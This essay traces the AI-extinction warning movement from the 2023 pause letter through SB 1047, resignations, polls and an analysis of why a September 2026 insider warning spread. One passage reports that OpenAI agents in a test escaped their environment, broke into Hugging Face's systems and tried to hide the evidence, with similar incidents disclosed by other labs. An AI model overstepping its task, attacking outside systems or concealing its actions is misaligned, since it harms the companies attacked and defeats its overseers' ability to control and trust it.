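ChatGPT gave the worried minority a mass audience. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published a letter that called on AI companies to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Yoshua Bengio, Russell and Musk signed it, and it eventually drew more than 30,000 signatures. None of the leading companies paused. Salon's *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse* points out that Musk announced his own AI company four months later.

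The letter was easy to attack because it made several claims at once. Critics who focused on present harms disliked its talk of powerful "digital minds", and companies asked what anyone would do with a six-month pause. Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought it asked for far too little. He called in *Time* for an international ban on training the largest systems and said governments should be willing to bomb data centres that broke it, which was the only part many readers remembered.

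On 1 May 2023, Geoffrey Hinton announced that he had left Google so that he could speak freely about the risks of AI. He was 75 and said part of him regretted his life's work. He had thought machines cleverer than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but he no longer did. Journalists had heard the same warning from Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk, but they could not dismiss Hinton as someone who didn't understand the technology.

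At the end of May a charity called the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. David Krueger, a researcher at Cambridge, had suggested that a short statement would win wider agreement than a long letter. The charity explained that people still found it difficult to speak up about the most extreme risks. If they were keeping quiet because they wrongly thought few others shared their worry, a list of names could help to correct that belief. Hinton, Bengio and more than 100 professors of AI signed, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

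This statement was probably the most effective of the letters. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, said his government was looking at the risk very carefully. In November he hosted an international summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed that the most advanced AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Britain and the United States set up institutes to test new models. The statement was not the only cause, since ChatGPT had already alarmed many officials.

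Its brevity also limited what it could achieve. People could sign it whether they wanted to ban superintelligence or build it first, and the company leaders gave up nothing by signing. Some critics suspected that the leaders wanted publicity or rules that suited them. Because the sentence called for no particular action, nobody could say afterwards whether a company had broken its word.

### Resignations and a vetoed law

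By 2024 parts of the worried minority had given up on solving the problem through research alone. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) announced that policy and public communication were now the organization's top priority. MIRI had become more pessimistic about solving alignment in time and somewhat more hopeful that governments would agree to stop. In *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*, Duleba (2024) wrote that the aim was to persuade the major powers to shut down development of the most advanced AI worldwide. By December MIRI (2024) was calling an extinction-level catastrophe "extremely likely" unless governments suspended research on such AI.

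People inside the companies were also losing patience. In May 2024 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, and Jan Leike left the company. OpenAI had promised a fifth of its computing power to the team they led, which worked on how to control superintelligence. Leike wrote publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind called in June for the right to warn the public without fear of punishment. The resignations had already won a narrow concession from OpenAI, which promised not to enforce agreements that stopped former staff from criticising it, but the company continued to develop AI.

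The most serious attempt to turn the warnings into law was SB 1047, a California bill written by state senator Scott Wiener. It applied to AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their makers would have had to test whether the models could help cause mass deaths or at least $500 million of damage, take reasonable care to prevent such harm, and be able to shut the models down. Hinton and Bengio supported the bill, while OpenAI, Google, Meta, Ng and LeCun opposed it.

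Both houses of the legislature passed the bill by large majorities, so the worried minority had persuaded most legislators in the industry's home state. In September 2024 the governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed it. He said the bill regulated models based on their size and cost, regardless of whether people were using them for anything risky, and that small models could be just as dangerous. This was a fair criticism of the threshold, but the bill's supporters replied that new dangers would appear first in the largest models. A year later Newsom signed a weaker law, SB 53, which requires large AI companies to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

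### Whether the warnings sped up the race

Some critics hold the worried minority partly responsible for the race it fears. In Salon, the philosopher Émile P. Torres argues that no group has done more to speed up AGI. Landau-Taylor (2025) makes a similar charge in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, although he sees no good reason to think that superintelligence is coming soon. Between them, the two critics list links between the worried minority and three leading AI companies.

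| Company | Links to people who feared AI |
|---|---|
| DeepMind, founded in 2010 | Its co-founder Demis Hassabis spoke at the Singularity Summit and then asked Peter Thiel, who had helped to start it, for money. Thiel invested $1.85 million. Jaan Tallinn, a major donor to work on AI risk, invested the next year. |
| OpenAI, founded in 2015 | Musk and Sutskever signed the 2015 open letter months before they co-founded the company. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker worried about AI, gave it $30 million in 2017. |
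| Anthropic, founded in 2021 | Its founders left OpenAI and gave alignment as a reason. Tallinn led its first large funding round, which raised $124 million. |

Sam Altman made much the same point in 2023, when he wrote that Yudkowsky had "got many of us interested in AGI" and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Salon concedes that Altman was partly teasing a critic, but the investments are documented. Landau-Taylor recalls asking two leaders of the worried minority in 2013, including the head of MIRI, whether raising awareness might inspire people to build what the minority feared. Both agreed that it might, but neither explained why the benefits would outweigh that risk.

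People who hear a warning that a powerful technology is dangerous also learn that it is possible, and they may act only on the second point. In 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb, and the letter helped start the American programme that built one.

It is much harder to show that there would have been no race without the warnings. Modern AI took off after 2012, when Hinton and two students, one of them Sutskever, showed that a large neural network could recognise pictures far better than earlier programs. Worry about superintelligence played no part in that result. Selman attributed the acceleration to more computing power, more data and the commercial interests of Google, Facebook and Baidu. Google researchers invented the type of network behind ChatGPT. These companies had strong reasons to compete regardless of the warnings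 on LessWrong.

The warnings probably did affect who led the race and when it became public. Google had chatbots before 2022 but was cautious about releasing them, and it hurried to do so after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Without OpenAI, the race might have become public a few years later. For someone who thinks each extra year of preparation lowers the risk of extinction, the earlier start is a serious harm. But the same warnings created the field of alignment research, and nobody knows how to weigh one effect against the other.

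Torres concludes that governments should stop listening to these people, and compares them to someone who drills a hole in a boat and then demands to be captain. The comparison supports only part of that conclusion, because people who helped create a danger can be a bad choice to manage it and still be right that it exists.

Landau-Taylor also predicted that if activists persuaded the American government that AI would decide the future of humanity, the government would develop the technology for military use rather than stop it. By the end of 2025 the government did treat AI as a race against China. But the officials in charge rejected the warnings about extinction, and they had heard about the power of AI from the industry as well as from activists.

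### Working inside the companies or against them

The worried minority has never agreed on how to treat AI companies. Those who joined argued that the race would continue without them and that alignment research needs access to the newest systems. Others in the minority replied that every talented recruit makes the systems more powerful, and that people who depend on a company for their income find it hard to oppose it.

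In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, several of them worried about alignment, worked out how to train an AI using people's judgements of its behaviour. Their method advanced safety by making language models more helpful and less offensive. It also advanced the AI race, because it made ChatGPT pleasant enough to attract 100 million users.

OpenAI had given its board the power to put humanity ahead of profit. In November 2023 the board, which included Sutskever and the policy researcher Helen Toner, dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with them. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. The board did not say that it had acted over safety, so the episode is not a clear test of whether a board could enforce safety. It does show that this board, despite its formal power, could not remove an executive when most of the staff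 objected.

The split became more open over time. Landau-Taylor reports that from 2015 leaders of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its money and time, invited AI companies to recruit at its conferences, and that prominent people who warned about AI began to speak against those companies in 2022. Landau-Taylor also reports that the camp first called its subject "AI safety", switched to "AI alignment" when others used the first term for smaller problems, and ended up known by its opponents' label, "doomers".

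This disagreement can help a movement. In experiments published in 2022, Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg found that when one group of activists used radical tactics, people became more supportive of a moderate group with the same cause. Radical demands alone did not have this effect. MIRI makes radical demands by conventional means, such as books and briefings, so on this evidence it may not have made the moderates look more reasonable. The split confused most outsiders, who heard some experts call for shutting the companies down while others who were just as worried worked for them.

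### Larger audiences and a hostile government

In 2025 the worried minority reached more people than before. In April Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI the year before, published *AI 2027* with several co-authors. The scenario follows a fictional AI company month by month. In one ending the company races ahead and AI kills nearly everyone, and in the other it slows down and keeps control. *AI 2027* gave readers a concrete story instead of an abstract argument. JD Vance, the American vice-president, said in May that he had read it. In September Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which became a *New York Times* bestseller.

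In October the Future of Life Institute published another statement, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. This demand was much more definite than the one-sentence statement of 2023, and the heads of the leading AI companies did not sign. The organisers sought support well beyond the technology world. Hinton and Bengio signed, as did Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, Susan Rice, a former adviser to Barack Obama, and Prince Harry. More than 100,000 people had signed within weeks. In a poll that the institute commissioned, 64% of Americans said that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was proven safe, or ever. As with climate change, however, such a poll does not measure how important people think the issue is compared with others.

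None of this had much effect in Washington. On taking office in January 2025, Trump had cancelled President Biden's order requiring companies to share safety test results with the government. In February Vance told an international summit in Paris that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". Some members of Congress had become interested in AGI, but after GPT-5 disappointed its users in August, White House advisers treated the warnings as refuted. In December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state laws on AI, which were almost the only binding rules the worried minority had won in the United States.

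Obsolete describes interviews held late that year with 20 people who worked on AI safety or policy. They remained committed but felt people in power were ignoring them. Kokotajlo said that AI policy "seems to be getting worse". Toner thought a small delay in AGI's arrival mattered less than the shift in expectations since ChatGPT, from many decades away to between a few years and twenty. Hinton had recently travelled to China with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, to explain the dangers to the Communist Party secretary of Shanghai. Hinton thought China's leaders understood the dangers much better because many of those leaders were engineers.

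## Why the warnings of 2026 reached the public

At the end of 2025 the worried minority felt that people in power were ignoring them. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had worked at Anthropic for four months, announced his resignation on X and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Within days his post had more than 100 million views.

Others had left AI companies with similar warnings but reached far fewer people. Lichtenberg notes that Jan Leike's post about leaving OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma's post about leaving Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026, which said that "the world is in peril", drew about 1 million in 48 hours. Coxon's post had at least 16 times as many views as Leike's and about 100 times as many as Sharma's.

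X's view counts include people who scroll past a post and repeat views by the same person, so they don't show how many people read it. But attention spread well beyond X. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September, 69% of Americans said they had followed the news that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*.

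The year 2026 is therefore something like a natural experiment. If people gave much the same warning several times and it reached a mass audience only once, the reason is probably something other than the argument. But the experiment is messy, because several circumstances changed within a few months and the warnings were not identical.

### From the July incidents to the call for a slowdown

In July OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. Investigators later found that nearly 700 OpenAI agents had taken part and tried to hide the evidence, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Called AI Safety a 'Hoax'*. The agents were pursuing a goal that people had set for a test, but nobody had told them to attack another company. Financial Express lists similar disclosures by Anthropic on 30 July, Meta on 5 August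 and Google on 18 September.

A week after OpenAI's disclosure, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter warning that companies might soon automate AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the systems. Because no company or country wanted to slow down alone, they asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways for everyone to slow down together. The signatories included Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (Metz and Ghaffary, *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*). Another signatory, the OpenAI co-founder John Schulman, wrote that the letter would help establish "common knowledge" that companies might need to coordinate. Yudkowsky had used the same term for what a fire alarm provides.

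Coxon raised the risk of extinction, which the letter had not mentioned. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* quotes him as writing that the people building AI earnestly believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He added that executives and senior researchers voiced this fear in private and toned it down for the press. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, quickly confirmed Coxon's account. Hubinger put the chance that AI would kill everyone within ten years at more than 10%, and said Anthropic had no plan yet to solve alignment for superintelligence. Samuel Marks, another researcher at the company, said that senior employees were generally more worried than junior ones.

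In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published four days after Coxon's post, Amodei (2026) called on the industry to improve its models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. His two main reasons were that AI was starting to help build its own successors and that OpenAI's agents had attacked another company. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* describes his plan. Outside evaluators would get the same access to a company's systems as its employees, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits, and other countries, including authoritarian ones, would eventually join them. Sam Altman and Elon Musk backed Amodei, and Altman promised to let outside evaluators into OpenAI.

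### How governments and other companies replied

President Trump rejected the warnings on 14 September. Business Standard's *Sick conspiracy against AI, data centres* reports that he called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX" and compared it with climate change, which he also calls a hoax. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. He also asked when the leaders of an industry had ever demanded rules that could bankrupt them. He meant this to criticize their business sense, but it is also a reason to doubt that they were warning people for profit.

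Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, called predictions of an AI apocalypse "complete nonsense" and said there was "zero chance" that AI would end the world by 2030. This contradicts Coxon's account of what AI's builders believed, but it doesn't cover most of the ten years Hubinger was talking about. Nvidia supplies much of the computing power that AI companies buy, so Huang had a commercial reason to oppose a slowdown. The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it* reports objections from people with less at stake. Emil Michael, the Defense Department's chief technology officer, thought people were getting caught up in a "doom loop". Gary Marcus took cyberattacks and disinformation seriously but knew of no realistic way for AI to kill everyone.

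The first Chinese response was also hostile. The Global Times, a state newspaper quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance.

Members of Congress from both parties were more receptive. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, the Republican senator Ted Cruz, who had long argued that the United States must beat China in AI, called the risks "dangerous and frightening". The Democratic senator Chris Murphy accused the companies of being in a "blind race to build a death machine first". Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to Common Dreams, the bill would ban superintelligence, pause advanced AI development until the government had written safety rules, and create a cabinet-level agency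 to oversee AI.

Trump chose a voluntary agreement instead. Around the end of September, he announced that Nvidia, SpaceX, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google had accepted a set of safety principles, including work with independent auditors. CNA's *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously* points out that the agreement has no stated consequences for a company that ignores it.

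### What had changed by December

In the elections on 3 November, Democrats won control of both houses of Congress, starting in January. Nine days later Trump's task force on AI discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report attacks by AI agents, a smaller version of the danger the president had called a hoax two months earlier. According to IBTimes UK, the administration had not announced any requirement to report such attacks.

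Later that month Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that superintelligence was arriving and that people could lose control of it, a danger Mark Zuckerberg had played down in his manifesto. Will Fithian, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, objected that Wang had not said Meta would slow down or that governments should make it do so. The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein said that superintelligence wasn't coming and that the real danger was the people who controlled the technology.

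Amodei's follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed principles for legislation and listed steps that Anthropic was taking voluntarily. He also objected to treating AI as a roll of the dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because the risk depends on what developers and governments do. The warning is fair given how people use p(doom), although someone who gives a figure may already have allowed for what developers and governments are likely to do.

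On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on all countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He indicated that international principles should come before a British law. Also in November, an essay in Qiushi, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, warned that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. The Global Times had responded very differently two months earlier.

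By early December, neither the American Congress nor the British Parliament had passed a binding law to limit the development of superintelligence. American voters approved more than 30 local measures in November, but these were restrictions on data centres, the buildings full of computers on which AI runs.

### What Americans told pollsters

Headlines that autumn reported that anywhere from a third to nearly three-quarters of Americans feared for humanity's survival. Most of this difference comes from how pollsters worded their questions and added up the answers. In a Politico poll, for example, 17% said AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one, according to Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026). Politico reported the total, 63%. The table compares this with results from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the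 Reuters/Ipsos poll that CNA reported, and an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

| Poll in 2026 | Subject of the question | Strongest answers | Total with milder answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politico, 13–15 September | Risk that AI will destroy humanity | 37% (almost certain or significant) | 63% (adding moderate) |
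| Quinnipiac, published 30 September | Concern that future AI could threaten human survival | 38% (very concerned) | 73% (adding somewhat concerned) |
| Reuters/Ipsos, early October | Whether AI could get out of control and put humankind's future at risk | Not reported | 62% |
| ABC/Post/Ipsos, October | Risk of human extinction from the growth of AI | 33% (high risk) | Not reported |

In the three polls that report how many people chose the strongest answer, the share was between 33% and 38%. The larger totals include people who were only somewhat concerned or who saw a "moderate" risk, and respondents may have meant different things by that word. When Coleman and colleagues asked Americans for a number, the median estimate of the chance of extinction from any cause this century was 5%.

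Americans found other dangers from AI more likely. In the ABC/Post/Ipsos poll, 73% saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computers, 65% that it would eliminate many jobs, and 62% that people would lose the ability to make decisions without it. More people also feared misuse than loss of control. When Quinnipiac asked people to choose, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm, and 33% about AI agents doing harm on their own. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a similar ranking from a poll in mid-September.

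Support for slowing AI also depended on the wording. In the Politico poll, 48% wanted to pause development and 31% wanted it to continue. In the September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55% said slowing down would be good and 13% said it would be bad, with the rest unsure or not answering. Among people with an opinion, 61% supported a pause and 81% supported slowing down. Quinnipiac offered four choices, and 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, while another 47% wanted them to slow down.

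Americans' views on competing with China over AI seem contradictory in the same way. CBS found that most Americans thought the United States must develop AI faster than China. But when Reuters/Ipsos made people choose, 73% said safe and responsible development was more important, and 23% said staying ahead was. Someone can want the United States to stay ahead and still put safety first, so a politician could quote either poll accurately and still mislead people about what the public wants.

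Pollsters can tell whether Coxon's warning changed anyone's mind only by asking the same question before and after it. Reuters/Ipsos did this, and found that 62% of voters in October 2026 thought AI could get out of control and endanger humankind, about the same as in August 2025. Over the same period, the share who opposed letting AI choose the targets of military strikes rose from 49% to 57%, so the poll could detect a change in opinion.

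Answers to other repeated questions also changed little. Quinnipiac found almost no change since March in how many people expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. In Reuters/Ipsos polls, the share who thought AI was having a negative effect on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, but the September poll's margin of error was 3 points. The November exit poll results reported in the news were about data centres and AI in general, not extinction.

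The warnings of 2026 drew far more attention to the risk of human extinction from AI without convincing many more Americans that it was real. A majority already agreed in 2025 that AI could endanger humankind, at a time when the worried minority thought nobody was listening. Similarly, during the pandemic people paid less attention to climate change but did not worry less about it.

There are signs that opinion may divide by party, as it did on climate change. In the Politico poll, 34% of people on the right and 43% on the left gave one of the two strongest answers, a 9-point gap. In the ABC/Post/Ipsos poll in October, 24% of Republicans and 40% of Democrats saw a high risk of extinction, a 16-point gap. Trump's "hoax" posts came during the Politico poll, so they could have widened the gap. But Politico grouped people by their 2024 vote and asked a different question, which may explain the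 difference.

### Four warnings compared

Four explanations for the surge of attention are common: that people had seen AI systems do harm, that the warning came from insiders, that anger over data centres and jobs had made people receptive, and that the post spread largely because others were already sharing it. The earlier warnings help to test these explanations.

| | Leike, May 2024 | Sharma, February 2026 | Employees' letter, July 2026 | Coxon, September 2026 |
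|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Views on X** | 6.1 million | About 1 million in 48 hours | No comparable figure | Over 100 million within days |
| **Main message** | OpenAI was neglecting safety | The world is in peril | The world needs ways to slow AI down | AI could kill everyone by 2030 |
| **July incidents** | Two years later | Five months later | A week earlier | Seven weeks earlier |
| **Local data centres** | Hardly an issue | Opinion was turning | About 70% opposed | At least 71% opposed |

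Coxon's and Leike's warnings differ in every row of the table, so comparing them can't show which differences mattered. The July letter is a better comparison. It came out after the first incident and after most Americans had turned against data centres, and it had multiple signatories, who were more senior than Coxon. Yet Lichtenberg counts it among the warnings that drew a much weaker response. Neither the incidents nor the anger over data centres can fully explain why Coxon's post drew a much stronger response six weeks later.

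But other things happened in those six weeks. Anthropic and Meta had disclosed their incidents, though Google had not yet disclosed its own. Altman and other OpenAI leaders said just before Coxon's post that AI was entering a frightening phase. On the day he resigned, OpenAI published its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which Alberto cites as a sign of how quickly AI was advancing. The elections were only eight weeks away.

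### Visible incidents

AI systems began breaking into real companies in July 2026, but the share of voters who thought AI could endanger humankind was no higher in October than 14 months earlier. If people had been calm because they couldn't remember an AI disaster, seeing these incidents should have made them much more afraid. Either the incidents didn't affect the share, or they raised it and something else lowered it again before pollsters asked.

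After a summer in which AI hacked several companies but killed nobody, people may have become more worried about hacking in particular. More than twice as many Americans saw a high risk of AI hacking as saw a high risk of AI causing extinction, which would be a sensible response to those events. But nobody can tell how much the fear of hacking had grown without an earlier poll that used the same wording.

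The incidents could still have helped Coxon persuade people to listen. People who hear a warning look for signs that it is true, and by September they could find some. Representative Lori Trahan, for example, replied to the warning by pointing out that powerful models were breaking out of their labs. Sharma had no such incidents to point to in February. The incidents also influenced insiders directly. Amodei gave OpenAI's as a reason for changing his mind about how fast the industry should go.

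### Insiders as messengers

The authority of the messenger does not explain the surge, because the most eminent people did not draw the largest audiences. Coxon was almost unknown, while Geoffrey Hinton had won a Nobel Prize, Leike had jointly led OpenAI's work on controlling superintelligence, and Amodei had told Axios in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly".

Coxon's lack of seniority may have mattered less because Hubinger immediately backed him. The Axios article *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* says that this made the warning "vastly more explosive". Hubinger still worked for Anthropic, and was admitting that his employer had no plan for the danger it was creating. *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. But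 Hubinger replied so soon that the view counts can't show how far Coxon's post would have spread without him.

The July letter may also have attracted less attention because it involved no conflict with an employer. Executives signed it, Anthropic publicly supported it, and Altman told reporters that OpenAI's researchers had helped to shape it, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). Readers could easily take it for an industry statement, and 74% of Americans told Quinnipiac they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Coxon, by contrast, had given up his shares and was accusing those leaders of recklessness.

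People may have been surprised more by who believed in the danger than by the danger itself. Axios attributes the panic to millions of people discovering that AI researchers routinely calculate the odds of human extinction. It compares a 10% estimate to Boeing's head of safety saying, just before take-off, that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. Surprise at who was worried would help explain why the polls hardly moved. A person who already thought AI might get out of control could keep the same estimate of the risk and still be shocked to learn that the people building it agreed.

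The effect of the warnings' wording is hard to separate from the effect of who gave them. Leike complained that OpenAI was neglecting safety, while Coxon said that AI could kill everyone within a few years, though Lichtenberg calls their posts nearly identical. Messages about extinction came last in a 2025 test by Trippenbach and colleagues, which suggests that Coxon's blunter post should have done worse. But the messages in that test did not come from a named insider, and people chose the ones they found compelling, not the ones they would pass on. A bleak warning can spread well without persuading everyone who sees it, as the gloomy message did in the 63-country climate experiment.

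Researchers could test these possibilities by showing people the same warning attributed to a junior employee, a chief executive or an outside professor, with and without a colleague's confirmation. If people responded similarly to every version, that would suggest the messenger matters less than commentators assumed in September.

### Anger over data centres and jobs

On this explanation, the public was already angry with AI companies for other reasons, and Coxon's warning gave people something more serious to accuse them of. Lichtenberg reports that polls by Heatmap, Echelon Insights and Gallup all found that Americans turned against data centres in February and March 2026. Until then they had been about evenly split between support, opposition and no opinion. By May seven in ten opposed having one in their own area, according to Gallup figures in Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser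 of the Midterms* (2026). The New Republic's *Trump Tries to Push AI Conspiracy in Order to Protect His Agenda* cites an August Heatmap survey that put the share at 75%. More Americans objected to living near a data centre than near a nuclear power station.

People objected to data centres mainly because of noise, water use and the cost of electricity. In a Reuters/Ipsos survey, 77% worried that data centres would raise electricity prices. In the first three months of 2026, local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion. People also worried about jobs. In an October Reuters/Ipsos survey, 84% of voters said AI threatened American workers, while 60% said illegal immigration did.

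The timing of the earliest warnings fits this explanation well. When Hinton left Google in 2023 and Leike left OpenAI in 2024, few people objected to data centres, and Sharma resigned just as opinion was turning against them. CBS also found that people who expected AI to take jobs were more pessimistic about it in other ways. But anger over jobs could lead to fear of AI, fear of AI could make people expect job losses, or a general distrust of technology could cause both.

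The anger seems more likely to have affected politicians than to have made the public believe in the danger of extinction. Opposition to data centres grew from about a third of Americans to more than 70%, while the share who thought AI could endanger humankind stayed at about 62%. By September, senators from both parties knew that voters disliked the industry, so they risked little by taking a frightening post seriously. Sanders had already proposed a moratorium on data centres and a ban on superintelligence.

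Politicians talked mostly about data centres in their campaigns. IBTimes Australia's *AI Industry Faces Reckoning as Democrats Win Congress* reports that campaigns and outside groups spent $173 million on advertisements about data centres during the general election, almost all of them negative. In an NBC exit poll, 56% of voters said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. This is consistent with reports that voters ranked AI below other issues, because voters could call several issues major factors without ranking them. The question also combined AI with data centres, so the result doesn't show how many voters had extinction in mind.

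The election results are weaker evidence than they look. Newsweek rated members of Congress on AI and found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost their seats had favoured the industry, but it would need to compare them with the Republicans who kept their seats. If about 87% of all House Republicans favoured the industry, those who lost were no different from the rest in this respect.

In PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026), the Associated Press notes that Democrats who took a hard line on data centres won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia from Republicans. It is hard to tell how much this helped them in Texas, because the Republican governor, Greg Abbott, had also moved against data centres over the summer. Mint's *US midterms 2026* (2026) attributes the Democrats' victories to rising prices, corruption and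 economic policy as well.

Newsweek also found that the two parties in Congress were far apart on data centres but close on AI safety. Campaigners against extinction could gain by joining the backlash against data centres, as Sanders did. But if voters come to see AI safety and data centres as one issue, members of Congress may divide over safety too. Limits on data centres also address the danger of extinction only indirectly, by making computing power scarcer, and companies could build elsewhere.

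### A cascade

The last explanation is that Coxon's warning could have spread even if nothing about him or his message was special. Some posts reach a few influential accounts early, and other people then share them because so many already have. Lichtenberg suggests that something as trivial as timing or X's algorithm may have determined which warning spread.

An experiment published in 2006 shows how much luck can matter. Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts let more than 14,000 people listen to unknown songs and download the ones they liked. The researchers divided some of the participants among eight separate groups and showed them how often others in their group had downloaded each song. Songs that became hits in one group often did much worse in another. Quality still mattered, because the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well. With different luck, Sharma's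 warning might have been the famous one in 2026.

This explanation is hard to test because nobody can replay the events. An availability cascade, in which repetition makes a claim seem plausible, is easier to test because it predicts a change in belief. After 150 million views and weeks of news coverage, more people should have thought that AI could endanger humankind. Polls showed no such increase by early October, which is evidence against a large cascade of belief. The polls fit better with a cascade of attention, in which people share and discuss a warning without changing their minds. They also fit the explanations based on insiders and on anger, if those explain what people noticed rather than what they believed.

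A cascade may also have happened among AI researchers. In the weeks after the July letter showed how many of them wanted the option to slow down, Coxon resigned, Hubinger and Marks backed him, and an OpenAI safety researcher, Julie Steele, said the industry needed to slow down. The threshold model predicts this pattern when people are willing to speak only after others have. Coxon's account of executives who were frightened in private also fits. But Amodei and Hinton had been giving alarming estimates in public for years, and the summer's incidents gave researchers new reasons to worry. Comparing anonymous surveys of AI company staff from before and after July could show whether they had become more afraid or only more willing to say so.
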